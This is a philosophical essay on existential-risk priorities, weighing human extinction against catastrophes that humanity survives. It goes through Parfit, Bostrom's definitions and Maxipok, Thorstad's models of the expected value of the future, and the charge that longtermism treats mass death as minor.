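# Extinction-focused priorities and the weight given to catastrophes that humanity survives

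## Global catastrophe, collapse, extinction and existential risk

Nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and the loss of control over advanced AI could all harm people in every part of the world. Researchers and funders who work on these dangers have to decide which matter most. One influential approach ranks disasters mainly by their effect on the far future, and it puts human extinction far above a catastrophe that kills billions of people but leaves survivors.

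Discussions of the subject usually begin with a thought experiment from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was "very much greater" than the difference between the first and second, but he expected most people to say the opposite.

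Parfit reasoned that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, he wrote, civilization so far would take up a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds if it is 5,000 years old). A war that killed everyone would also prevent the rest of that history. Parfit thought two different groups would agree with him: classical utilitarians, who care about the total sum of happiness, and people who care more about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, where the highest achievements probably lie in future centuries. Both groups' reasons for agreeing assume that the surviving 1% would go on to have most of that future, which Parfit did not argue for.

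He seems to have been right about majority opinion. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on a study in which researchers presented versions of the case to 1,251 members of the British public. In one version, where the lesser disaster kills 80% of people, under a quarter of those asked judged the gap between 80% and 100% to be greater than the gap between no disaster and 80%.

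Critics object that extinction-focused priorities treat the deaths of billions as a minor matter so long as somebody survives. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports the further objection that focusing on humanity as a whole and on hypothetical future lives may draw attention away from catastrophes that existing people, particularly marginalised and indigenous peoples, already suffer.

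Much of this dispute comes from loose use of a few terms, which also affects how risk estimates are compared. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, and experts surveyed in 2008 put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19%. The numbers are close, and ÓhÉigeartaigh calls the estimates similar, but Ord's also covers futures in which people survive in permanently ruined circumstances.

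### How bad is a global catastrophe?

A global catastrophe is an event that does severe damage worldwide. In their edited survey *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković use the term loosely, for anything from a volcanic eruption to an economic collapse or a worldwide tyranny. They exclude a disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, but include one that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, even if some region escapes unharmed. They saw no need for a precise cut-off between those points, so an event that kills fewer than 10 million people may also qualify.

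By this definition, global catastrophes have happened many times. Bostrom and Cirkovic list the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 influenza, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, among others.

Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) use a much higher threshold in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation. Their definition, which the news site ScienceAlert quotes, requires the deaths of "approximately a tenth of the world's population" or a comparable impact. Rhodes, Baum and colleagues (2016) use the same threshold in *Resetting the frame* and observe that the present generation has never experienced such an event directly. A tenth of today's population of just over eight billion is more than 800 million people, about eighty times the figure that Bostrom and Cirkovic treat as clearly sufficient.

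The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, according to the estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. It was a global catastrophe by the 2008 standard, but its death toll alone falls well short of the 2016 standard.

Neither definition has an upper limit, so the extinction of humanity is also a global catastrophe. Contrasting extinction with disasters that people survive requires a narrower term. A non-existential catastrophe is a global catastrophe after which humanity survives and keeps its long-term prospects.

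### Collapse and extinction

Civilizational collapse is the worldwide failure of government and of the systems that supply food, water and power. A plague could kill a great many people without causing collapse if ministries and power stations kept running with reduced staff. A breakdown in supply could kill far more people than the event that caused it. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the astronomer Martin Rees's point that cities would quickly become uninhabitable without power and food deliveries.

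"Recovery" after a collapse is ambiguous, because population might return without industry, or industry without decent government. An unrecovered collapse is one that people survive without ever regaining what they lost.

Human extinction is the death of every human being, or the end of the species. To cause it, a catastrophe would have to reach people in nearly every environment on Earth and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three layers of protection against extinction in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. People may prevent the catastrophe, respond before it becomes global, or survive it because humanity is so scattered, with some groups isolated for months at a time and others holding years of stored food. A few survivors might then rebuild.

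Extinction needs a careful definition when people treat it as the thing to avoid. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will certainly die out at some point, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe must be *premature* extinction. She also holds that the species itself is not what matters, since it would be no disaster if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into a different species with equally rich lives. She therefore defines the event to worry about as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth.

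### Bostrom's grid and his four classes

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced a category wider than extinction. He sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and by intensity, meaning how badly. Scope could be personal, local or global. Intensity could be endurable, where the victims can recover or find ways to cope, or terminal, where the event annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly. This gives six boxes:

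| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defines an existential risk as a threat that, if it happened, would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or severely and permanently reduce its potential. Either outcome is an existential catastrophe.

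"Endurable" is an unfortunate word for some of the disasters it covers. Bostrom classed a conventional world war as endurable, along with a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that such events would be extremely horrible and could well be terminal for persecuted groups. A war that killed most of humanity would fall into the same category as a global recession, as long as humanity recovered. The grid separates permanent disasters from temporary ones, but it doesn't help rank the endurable ones.

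Bostrom and Cirkovic later added an "imperceptible" level of intensity to the grid, and a "trans-generational" level of scope, which covers effects on everyone who could come to exist. In this version, global catastrophic risks are those of global or trans-generational scope and endurable or terminal intensity. Existential risks are the most extreme of these, with trans-generational scope and terminal intensity. *A New Typology of Risks*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, fairly objects that personal, local and global describe a risk's reach in space, while trans-generational describes its reach in time. A genocide takes away all the later generations of a people, but it still counts as "local" in the grid.

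Bostrom's 2002 paper also divides existential catastrophes into four classes. The classes rely on his notion of posthumanity, a stage at which technology has greatly extended human capacities.

- Bangs: intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, through accident or deliberate destruction.
- Crunches: human life continues, but something permanently blocks its development into posthumanity.
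- Shrieks: some form of posthumanity arrives, but it realizes only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilization arises and then drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have vanished or almost vanished.

Of Bostrom's four categories, only a bang requires everyone to die in a disaster. The other three depend on a view about which futures are worth having. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the criticism that Bostrom's picture of a desirable future draws heavily on transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings through technology, and that most people now alive would probably not share it. Someone who sees nothing wrong with staying human will not regard every crunch as a catastrophe. It is much easier to agree that an unrecovered collapse, with survivors at bare subsistence for the rest of human history, would be one.

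### Expected value and the trouble with "potential"

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A programme that is certain to save 1,000 people has an expected value of 1,000 lives. One with a 1% chance of saving a million has an expected value of 10,000 lives, although it will most likely save nobody. This reasoning can give great weight to a very large disaster even when it is improbable.

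Greaves clarifies what it means to lose "potential". If potential means the value of the best future that remains possible, hardly anything destroys it. She imagines a totalitarian world government that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. The best future is still possible, yet the takeover surely counts as an existential catastrophe.

A definition by actual results has a different defect. You help a stranger across the road, and through some untraceable chain of accidents this leads to a permanent tyranny a century later. Judged by its results, your good deed was an existential catastrophe. Greaves does not think this verdict absurd, but she prefers to ask what an event does to the *expected* value of the future. Roughly, an event C counts if

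E(V) − E(V after C) > α × [E(V) − E(V after X)]

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. She allows that 90% or 50% would be reasonable choices for α.

To apply this to the dictatorship, suppose for illustration that extinction scores 0, a free future 100 and a future under the regime 5, and that the expected value before the takeover was 80. After the takeover, with a 1% chance of a free future and a 99% chance of a future under the regime, the expected value is about 6. The takeover destroys around 93% of the expected value, which is enough to count at either setting of α, even though the best possible future still scores 100.

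If the regime's permanence is a secret, discovering it would sharply lower everyone's expectations, but the discovery would only reveal a catastrophe that had already happened. Greaves therefore considers what an event would cause rather than what it would merely be evidence of.

Greaves also requires that the loss be permanent, which bears directly on the critics' charge. In one hypothetical case, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in unrelieved torture, and life returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, the loss of value could equal that of extinction. Greaves would exclude this case from the definition because she considers it unrealistic and wants to concentrate on lasting losses. That is a sensible way to focus research, but it means that "existential" doesn't simply describe the worst things that could happen, and that a disaster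 that doesn't qualify isn't necessarily less bad than one that does.

### Five cases

| Case | Global catastrophe? | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills half of humanity | Yes | No | No, if long-term prospects survive |
| A nuclear winter kills 90%, and the survivors' descendants recover | Yes | No | No |
| A nuclear winter kills 90%, and they never recover | Yes | No | Yes |
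| A permanent world dictatorship | Yes for Bostrom and Cirkovic; under the 10% definition, only as a "comparable impact" | No | Yes, if it makes life drastically worse |
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pandemic would kill about four billion people, while the dictatorship might take power without killing anyone. But only the dictatorship is an existential catastrophe, so a person who ranks catastrophes by existential risk alone will put it first.

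The two nuclear winters are harder to classify than the table suggests. (Nuclear winter is the cold and famine that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight.) Each kills more than seven billion people, and nobody can tell them apart when the skies clear. A definition based on actual results puts them in different categories, but it can't be applied until centuries later. On Greaves's approach, the category depends on the odds. Suppose that full recovery would restore all the expected value of the future and that permanent failure would leave none. The share lost is then the probability that survivors never recover. With α at 50%, a nuclear winter that leaves a 60% chance of permanent failure is an existential catastrophe, and one that leaves a 40% chance is not, although that is still a serious risk.

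No definition can settle how much worse existential catastrophes are than other global catastrophes. Bostrom and Cirkovic say the answer depends very sensitively on controversial questions of value, above all on how much weight to give the lives of possible future people.

### Longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its strong version holds that effects on the long-term future are the most important feature of the most important decisions. Longtermists typically place a high value on the lives of people not yet born and on what humanity might still achieve. Many favour work to reduce existential risk, in line with Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

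Longtermists are committed to caring about extinction alone only if they also accept a further claim about what happens to survivors. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, describes a perspective on which the value of the very long-term future overwhelms other moral considerations and humanity would eventually recover from any catastrophe short of outright extinction. It associates this perspective with Bostrom's former institute at Oxford and with some effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy gives a broader reason for its own interest in global catastrophes: a severe enough one might push civilization onto a worse long-term path, even if people survive it.

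## The argument for putting existential risk first

Bostrom made the case for this ranking mainly in two papers, *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Pieced together, his argument has six premises:

1. Lives add up in value, and an additional good life makes the world better.
2. The date of a life makes no difference to its value.
3. The future could hold vastly more lives than the present.
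4. An existential catastrophe would destroy all or nearly all of that future.
5. Lesser catastrophes would leave it intact, however many people they killed.
6. People alive today can reduce existential risk, at least slightly.

If all six are true, even a tiny reduction in existential risk does more expected good than almost anything else an altruist could do, including preventing a disaster that kills billions of people but leaves survivors.

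Bostrom thought the ethical premises could be relaxed somewhat. People who value friendship, character or the appreciation of beauty will reach the same conclusion as those who value only happiness, so long as they don't count one person's welfare for less because many others are also doing well. He also allowed "some degree" of discounting of future goods, but the rate would have to be very low. At a constant 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts about 1/20,000 as much as a life today, and the far future has almost no effect on the calculation.

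### The sums

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom supposes that humanity never leaves Earth and that its population stays at one billion for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He considers this a conservative estimate. The philosopher David Thorstad examines the calculation in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023).

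Now suppose that somebody reduces the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8. The expected gain is

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8

or 100 million lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save one person from dying of malaria. Saving 100 million people at that price would cost $500 billion.

His other estimates are far larger. In 2003 he imagined a civilization spread across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars, so ten billion people around each star would make a population of 10^23. If computers ran simulated minds instead, he thought the same region could support 10^38 lives per century.

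By 2013 Bostrom was using a figure of 10^52 lives, again assuming that most would be simulated. He gave this figure a 1% chance of being right and wrote that reducing existential risk by even one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. The forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* points out that the product is actually 10^30 lives, which is 10^21 times a billion. Bostrom's figure was too low by a factor of ten billion, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion.

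Bostrom concluded that altruists of this kind should care much more about safety than speed, even though, by his lowest estimate, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, and raising the chance of a billion-year future by one percentage point would make up for a delay of ten million years.

### Maxipok and its limits

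Maxipok, short for maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", turns the argument into advice. Any outcome short of existential catastrophe is OK in this sense, even a future in which four billion people die in a war and civilization later recovers. (Maxipok also ignores differences among the futures that avoid catastrophe, which is the target of Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*.)

Bostrom offered the rule as a rough guide for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, so it does not cover what someone owes their children or neighbours. He also said it was not absolutely valid, because there are moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe.

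Maxipok differs from maximin, the principle of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Extinction is possible whatever anyone does, so every action has much the same worst case. Bostrom pointed out that maximin would then favour whatever goes best if humanity is about to die out, which implies that we should all start partying. Maxipok depends on probabilities, so it favours a policy that cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, even though extinction remains the worst case.

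In his strongest wording, Bostrom wrote in 2003 that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being. But he thought that utilitarians who care mainly about existing people should regard it as very important but "not completely dominating", at least if nobody now alive will survive to enjoy the settlement of space.

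### How long would the future last?

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that the value of lives adds up and that it doesn't matter when those lives are lived, but he disputes the size of the stakes. Many people who prioritize existential risk also think the risk is very high, perhaps 20% this century. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he asks what follows if it stays that high.

His simplest model assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in each one. The chance of getting through one century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the value of all the centuries that humanity might survive gives

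expected value = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% in every century, the expected number of centuries humanity survives is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to four. If the risk is 0.1%, the expected number is 999.

With a population of one billion and a risk of 20% per century, the expected future contains four billion lives, compared with Bostrom's conservative figure of 10^16. If humanity survives this century, the expected total is five billion, including the lives in this century. Reducing this century's risk by 10^-8 therefore saves 10^-8 × 5 billion = 50 expected lives, compared with Bostrom's 100 million.

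Cutting this century's existential risk by a tenth adds the same amount to the expected future whether the risk is high or low, provided that later risks stay the same. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it to 18% for this century raises the expected future from 4 centuries to 4.1. If the risk is 2% per century, cutting it by a tenth for this century raises the expected future from 49 centuries to 49.1. A cut of one percentage point adds less when the risk is high: 0.05 centuries at 20%, compared with 0.5 at 2%. So people who try to make existential risk sound more important by arguing that it is very high may be weakening their own case, unless they expect the risk to fall later.

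Assuming that future centuries will be more valuable than this one strengthens the case for putting existential risk first, though mostly for people who think the risk is low. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth almost 50,000 times as much.

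A tenth of a century still amounts to a billion lives, assuming ten billion lives per century. Thorstad allows that work on existential risk could be quite valuable, but he disputes the claim that its value is astronomical.

### Other dangers and shrinking populations

Thorstad's *Three mistakes* extends the objection to specific programmes. One example comes from a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion programme to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that Earth would otherwise support ten billion people for a million years. In their most favourable case, each year of life saved would cost about 13 cents.

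But people who survive a plague may still die in some other catastrophe. When Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50 per year of life. It rises to $250 if the programme reduces biological risk only in this century, which seems more realistic than assuming that one investment will work for a million years. His rough benchmark for the best global health programmes is $100. At $250, the biosecurity programme might still be a good use of money, but it no longer looks overwhelmingly better than the alternatives.

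He also objects to estimates based on how many people a planet or galaxy could support. Fertility is below replacement level in most developed countries and falling elsewhere. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if it settles at around 1.66 births per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion people have yet to be born, even without a catastrophe. Nobody knows much about fertility a thousand years from now, but a projection from present trends is a better guide to how many people there will probably be than an estimate of how many space could support. Simulated minds might multiply much faster, and Thorstad acknowledges that views which take the largest populations seriously may have to focus on simulated minds instead of human beings.

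### The time of perils

The usual reply is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which existential risk will fall to a very low level. This time-of-perils hypothesis goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. If it is correct, surviving this century would give humanity the chance of an extremely long future.

Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the argument, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. The table gives his figures for cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in present centuries of human life.

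| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the perils last 50 centuries, humanity is very unlikely to reach safety and it hardly matters how safe it would be there.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they give little detail about how this would happen or how much safer it would make us. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but it might not protect them from an engineered disease, which could travel to Mars on a spacecraft. Ord estimates that natural risks are only a small part of existential risk over the next century, about one in ten thousand compared with a total of one in six.

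An economic argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner is more promising. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should become willing to spend more on safety. Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's original model made consumption the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider technology directly in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). They argue that once dangerous technologies exist, stopping development isn't safe either, and that faster progress can lower the total risk by producing technical solutions and the wealth to pay for safety sooner.

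The part about wealth relies on a planner who is willing to pay, and real governments may not behave like one. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes an opposing pressure, in which a greater danger of extinction makes people discount the future more heavily and so weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it.

Thorstad leaves out the reason many people now find most convincing, which is that advanced AI could remove the other dangers. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined a version of the hypothesis in which the main threat is AI that pursues the wrong goals and the solution is AI that does what people want. It identified 18 premises that this version might need, including that such AI could solve the other existential risks and keep them solved. It did not assign probabilities to the individual premises, but it suggested that anyone relying on this version alone would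 be acting on a probability below 1%.

That seems too pessimistic to me as a general verdict on the hypothesis, because the organisation itself says that some of the premises may be unnecessary and that there may be routes to safety without AI. It also quotes Carl Shulman, who thinks civilization is more than 50% likely to reach a robust state in which the risk approaches zero.

### Is a small chance of safety enough?

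Bostrom's defenders can rely on just a small chance that the time-of-perils hypothesis is true. In a forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord agreed that permanently high risk would reduce the benefits of avoiding near-term catastrophe from "overwhelming" to just "large", and said he had made a similar point in *The Precipice*. But he thought it more contentious to assume that risk will stay high than that it will fall. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so extinction rates can be very low. Ord wrote that Bostrom needs only a small chance, say one in a million, of risk falling to such a level.

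At a probability of one in a million, the conservative estimate of the expected future falls from 10^16 lives to about 10^10, and Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk would gain about 100 lives rather than 100 million. Ord's best guess was much higher than one in a million, however, and at 10% the gain would be ten million lives.

The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* explains why assuming a single constant rate of extinction risk can mislead. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, recur for as long as the weapons exist. Others may come only once. If humanity survives the arrival of superintelligent AI, for example, it may never face that danger again. We are also unsure what the long-run risk is, and this uncertainty makes the expected future longer. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, with a 90% chance that it stays at 20% per century afterwards and a 10% chance that it falls permanently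 to one in a million per century. The expected future is about 80,000 centuries. Replacing the two possible later risks with their average, 18% per century, would give an expected future of fewer than five centuries.

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's larger numbers. If there is a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible, and a 10% chance that people who escape one catastrophe will reach it before another kills them, preventing a catastrophe is 100 times less valuable than if both were certain. That reduction hardly matters if the starting figure is 10^52 lives.

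Thorstad has answered this kind of reply by arguing that losing between three and ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) still removes much of the advantage that longtermists claim, and leaves them less able to withstand further objections. He adds that risk has to fall and never rise again. If it drops for a few centuries and then rises from time to time, most of the enormous future disappears.

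*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that preventing extinction this century may mostly shift probability to only slightly better futures, such as one in which humanity dies out a little later. This is a fair warning against assuming that humanity will settle the galaxy if it survives this century. But the post goes too far in assuming that preventing extinction has practically no effect on the probability of the best futures. If survivors have a 10% chance of reaching lasting safety, preventing extinction makes that future more likely too.

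I think the replies succeed against the claim that high risk today makes the far future unimportant, but they make much of the expected value depend on futures that may be very unlikely. Tarsney (2023) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. He finds the case for longtermism robust for people who simply maximize expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule chances of astronomical value. For everyone else, the case may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious.

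### The premise about lesser catastrophes

Thorstad's models count every existential catastrophe as an extinction, so they don't directly compare extinction with a disaster that leaves survivors, but his results still affect that comparison. A disaster that killed 90% of eight billion people would kill 7.2 billion. Suppose it did no harm to the long-term future. If 10^16 lives lie ahead, extinction would mean the loss of over a million times as many lives as the disaster. If there are ten billion lives per century and the risk stays at 20% per century, only about 40 billion lie ahead, and extinction would mean the loss of about seven times as many lives as the disaster.

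Both comparisons assume that the disaster leaves the long-term future intact. A non-existential catastrophe does so by definition, but a nuclear war or a plague might not. Bostrom's ranking depends on the factual claim that disasters that kill most people but not everyone will nearly always be non-existential. He makes the same assumption when he describes past disasters as "mere ripples". Ord, in a passage that Rethink Priorities quotes, says that setbacks "won't be permanent unless they destroy our ability to recover", which leaves open how often mass death would do that.

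A small chance of permanent damage is enough to change the result. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of destroying humanity's long-term prospects. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the expected loss is 10^14 lives, more than 10,000 times the immediate death toll. Extinction is then only 100 times as bad as the disaster. If the disaster is also more than 100 times as likely as extinction, and equally easy to prevent, then preventing it should come first by Bostrom's own reasoning. If the chance of permanent damage is 10%, the disaster needs to be only more than ten times as likely.

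The priority given to preventing mass death depends on the fifth premise, that lesser catastrophes leave the future intact. Someone who rejects this premise could accept everything Bostrom says about the value of future lives, and his largest estimates of their number, and still give priority to preventing a war that would leave hundreds of millions of survivors.

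## The charge that mass death is treated as minor

Critics of this ranking usually quote two sentences by Bostrom that describe disasters killing millions or billions of people as small events in the history of the species.

Bostrom wrote the more famous passage in 2002, while explaining that people are unprepared for existential risks because they learned about danger by trial and error, from earthquakes, epidemics, the Chernobyl accident and two world wars. He wrote that such events are tragic "to the people immediately affected", but that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He added that none of them had made much difference to total happiness and suffering or decided the species' long-term future. Earlier in the paper, he warned that calling a global disaster "endurable" does not make it acceptable or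 unimportant.

The other sentence comes from *The Future of Humanity*, where Bostrom (2009) distinguishes extinction from disasters that some people survive, such as a plague that kills 95% of people but misses those who quarantine themselves in time. He wrote that the breakdown of global civilization would be a potentially recoverable setback, "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", a play on Neil Armstrong's words on the Moon. In his next sentence he said of collapse and existential catastrophe that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes".

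Both sentences rely on the fifth premise of his argument, that lesser catastrophes leave the future intact. In the 2009 paper he supported this premise by saying that it is hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but can never rebuild from.

### Three different accusations

Critics draw three accusations from sentences like these, and each needs its own premises.

- Callousness: people who talk this way have the wrong attitude to suffering. This assumes that the words express a settled attitude, and that a decent person judges a disaster by what happens to its victims and not by its share of all history.
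- Sacrifice: the ranking would license somebody to let millions of people die, or even to kill them, for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. This assumes that possible future lives count as much as present ones, that the right act is the one with the highest expected value, and that nothing else limits what people may do.
- Diversion: the ranking draws money and attention away from preventable deaths. This assumes that people act on it, that they would otherwise have saved more lives in the near future, and that work on existential risk doesn't make up the difference by preventing such deaths itself.

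Neither grief for famine victims nor tactlessness about their deaths shows how much a person gives to famine relief.

### Callousness

Émile Torres, who once wrote a book defending longtermism, has pressed this accusation hardest. In 2021 Torres published a short book titled *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* In a Current Affairs essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), Torres wrote that longtermists "trivialize past atrocities" and give themselves a "moral excuse" to minimize future ones. In another essay, for Aeon, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". A reader posted that line for discussion on MetaFilter under the title *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021).

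Other critics have had the same impression. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), calls longtermists "shockingly dismissive" of dangers that could kill huge numbers of people without ending humanity. Reviewers reacted similarly to *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. The New Republic's reviewer, in *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, thought he was treating climate change and nuclear war as "bumps on the road". Julian Baggini, in *Save the Children's Children*, wrote that if MacAskill is right, today's wars and the pandemic are destined to be "mere details of history". These are the reviewers' phrases, not MacAskill's, so they are better evidence of how the argument sounds to outsiders than of how longtermists feel.

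In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, accused Torres of selectively quoting the "massacre" line by leaving out the next sentence, about unimaginably bad outcomes. That complaint is fair, but it would not apply to the "ripples" line, because Torres's essay in *Current Affairs* includes Bostrom's words about the tragedy for those affected.

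Torres replied that the wider context made things worse for Bostrom, because his work as a whole relies heavily on "existential risk" and Maxipok and hardly at all on the words "unimaginably bad". Torres also insisted that the criticism was of Bostrom's stated view, not of Bostrom himself.

The missing sentence is good evidence about Bostrom's attitude, and Torres should have quoted it. But Torres is right that it doesn't change the advice. Two people who follow Maxipok strictly will spend the next dollar the same way, even if one regards a recoverable collapse as unimaginably bad and the other regards it as minor.

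Defenders can also say that a loss may be small compared with the whole future and still be large in absolute terms. A single child's death is a tiny fraction of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, but nobody concludes that it is a minor matter for the child. Likewise, 7.2 billion deaths would be an enormous loss even though they are less than a millionth of 10^16 lives. Bostrom made a similar distinction about climate change. Bostrom cited an estimate that unchecked warming would reduce welfare as much as a permanent 5 to 20% cut in consumption per person, and called this a huge harm in absolute terms, but said that other influences on economic growth would completely swamp it.

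This is a good answer to the charge that longtermists must regard mass death as trivial. It is less reassuring to people who need help, because funders compare uses of their money, and work to prevent a large harm gets no funding if it always ranks second.

### Sacrifice

In a Current Affairs essay, Torres illustrates this accusation with two buttons. One saves a million people alive now, and the other very slightly raises the chance that 10^14 future people will exist. Greaves and MacAskill had written that if 10^14 lives lie ahead, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives, because 10^14 × 10^-8 = 10^6. Torres says they would therefore have to toss a coin to choose between the buttons.

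Whoever presses the second button fails to rescue a million people but doesn't kill them. Torres then writes that in Bostrom's example the right thing is "to sacrifice billions of living human beings", which could mean letting them die or killing them. Kieran Setiya, in *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022), distinguishes the two. He supposes that humanity lasts another million years at a tenth of its present population, which makes 8 trillion future people. A one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction then saves 8 million expected lives. A utilitarian should let a million people die to achieve that cut, and should even kill a million people if the killing has no other bad effects.

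The blog post *Longtermism, or How to Get-Out-Of-Caring While Feeling Moral and Smart* quotes a critic of MacAskill who asks about lowering the probability of extinction by 0.0001%, or one in a million, while 100 million people die of neglect. For someone who only adds up expected lives, whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many lives would be lost to extinction.

| Lives that extinction would cost | Expected lives gained by the cut | Compared with 100 million deaths |
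|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 8,000 | Loses by 12,500 to 1 |
| 8 trillion (Setiya) | 8 million | Loses by 12.5 to 1 |
| 10^14 (Greaves and MacAskill) | 100 million | Breaks even |
| 10^16 (Bostrom's conservative figure) | 10 billion | Wins by 100 to 1 |

So a utilitarian who accepts Setiya's figure for the future would make his trade and refuse this one. If risk stays at 20% per century, as in Thorstad's pessimistic model, and each century contains ten billion lives, the cut in risk gains fewer than 50,000 expected lives and Setiya's trade is absurd. The trade looks good only to people who expect a very long or very populous future.

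Even then, many moral views forbid it. The next table is based on the assumptions that extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 lives and that the 100 million deaths have no further consequences.

| Moral view | Let 100 million die for the cut? | Kill 100 million for the cut? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected lives, present and future | Yes | Yes |
| Maximize expected lives among people now alive | No | No |
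| Do the most good, but never kill innocent people to do it | Yes | No |
| The same, but the ban on killing gives way if the stakes are high enough | Yes | Only if a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is enough |
| Compare people's claims one at a time, without adding them up | No | No |
| Ignore very small probabilities | No, if one in a million is small enough to ignore | No, on the same condition |

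Someone who compares claims one at a time would weigh each victim's certain death against the one-in-a-million risk of dying that each other living person avoids. Each victim has far more to lose than any of the others, and on this view people who may never exist have no claim.

Philosophers call the ban on killing a side constraint, a limit on what anyone may do to people, however good the result. Setiya himself says that effective altruists need not be utilitarians and that their altruism is bounded by respect for other people's rights. Balwit says much the same about longtermists. Neither Balwit nor Bostrom is a utilitarian, and many longtermists hedge between several moral theories instead of trusting one. Major longtermist organisations also publish advice against causing harm for the sake of a good goal.

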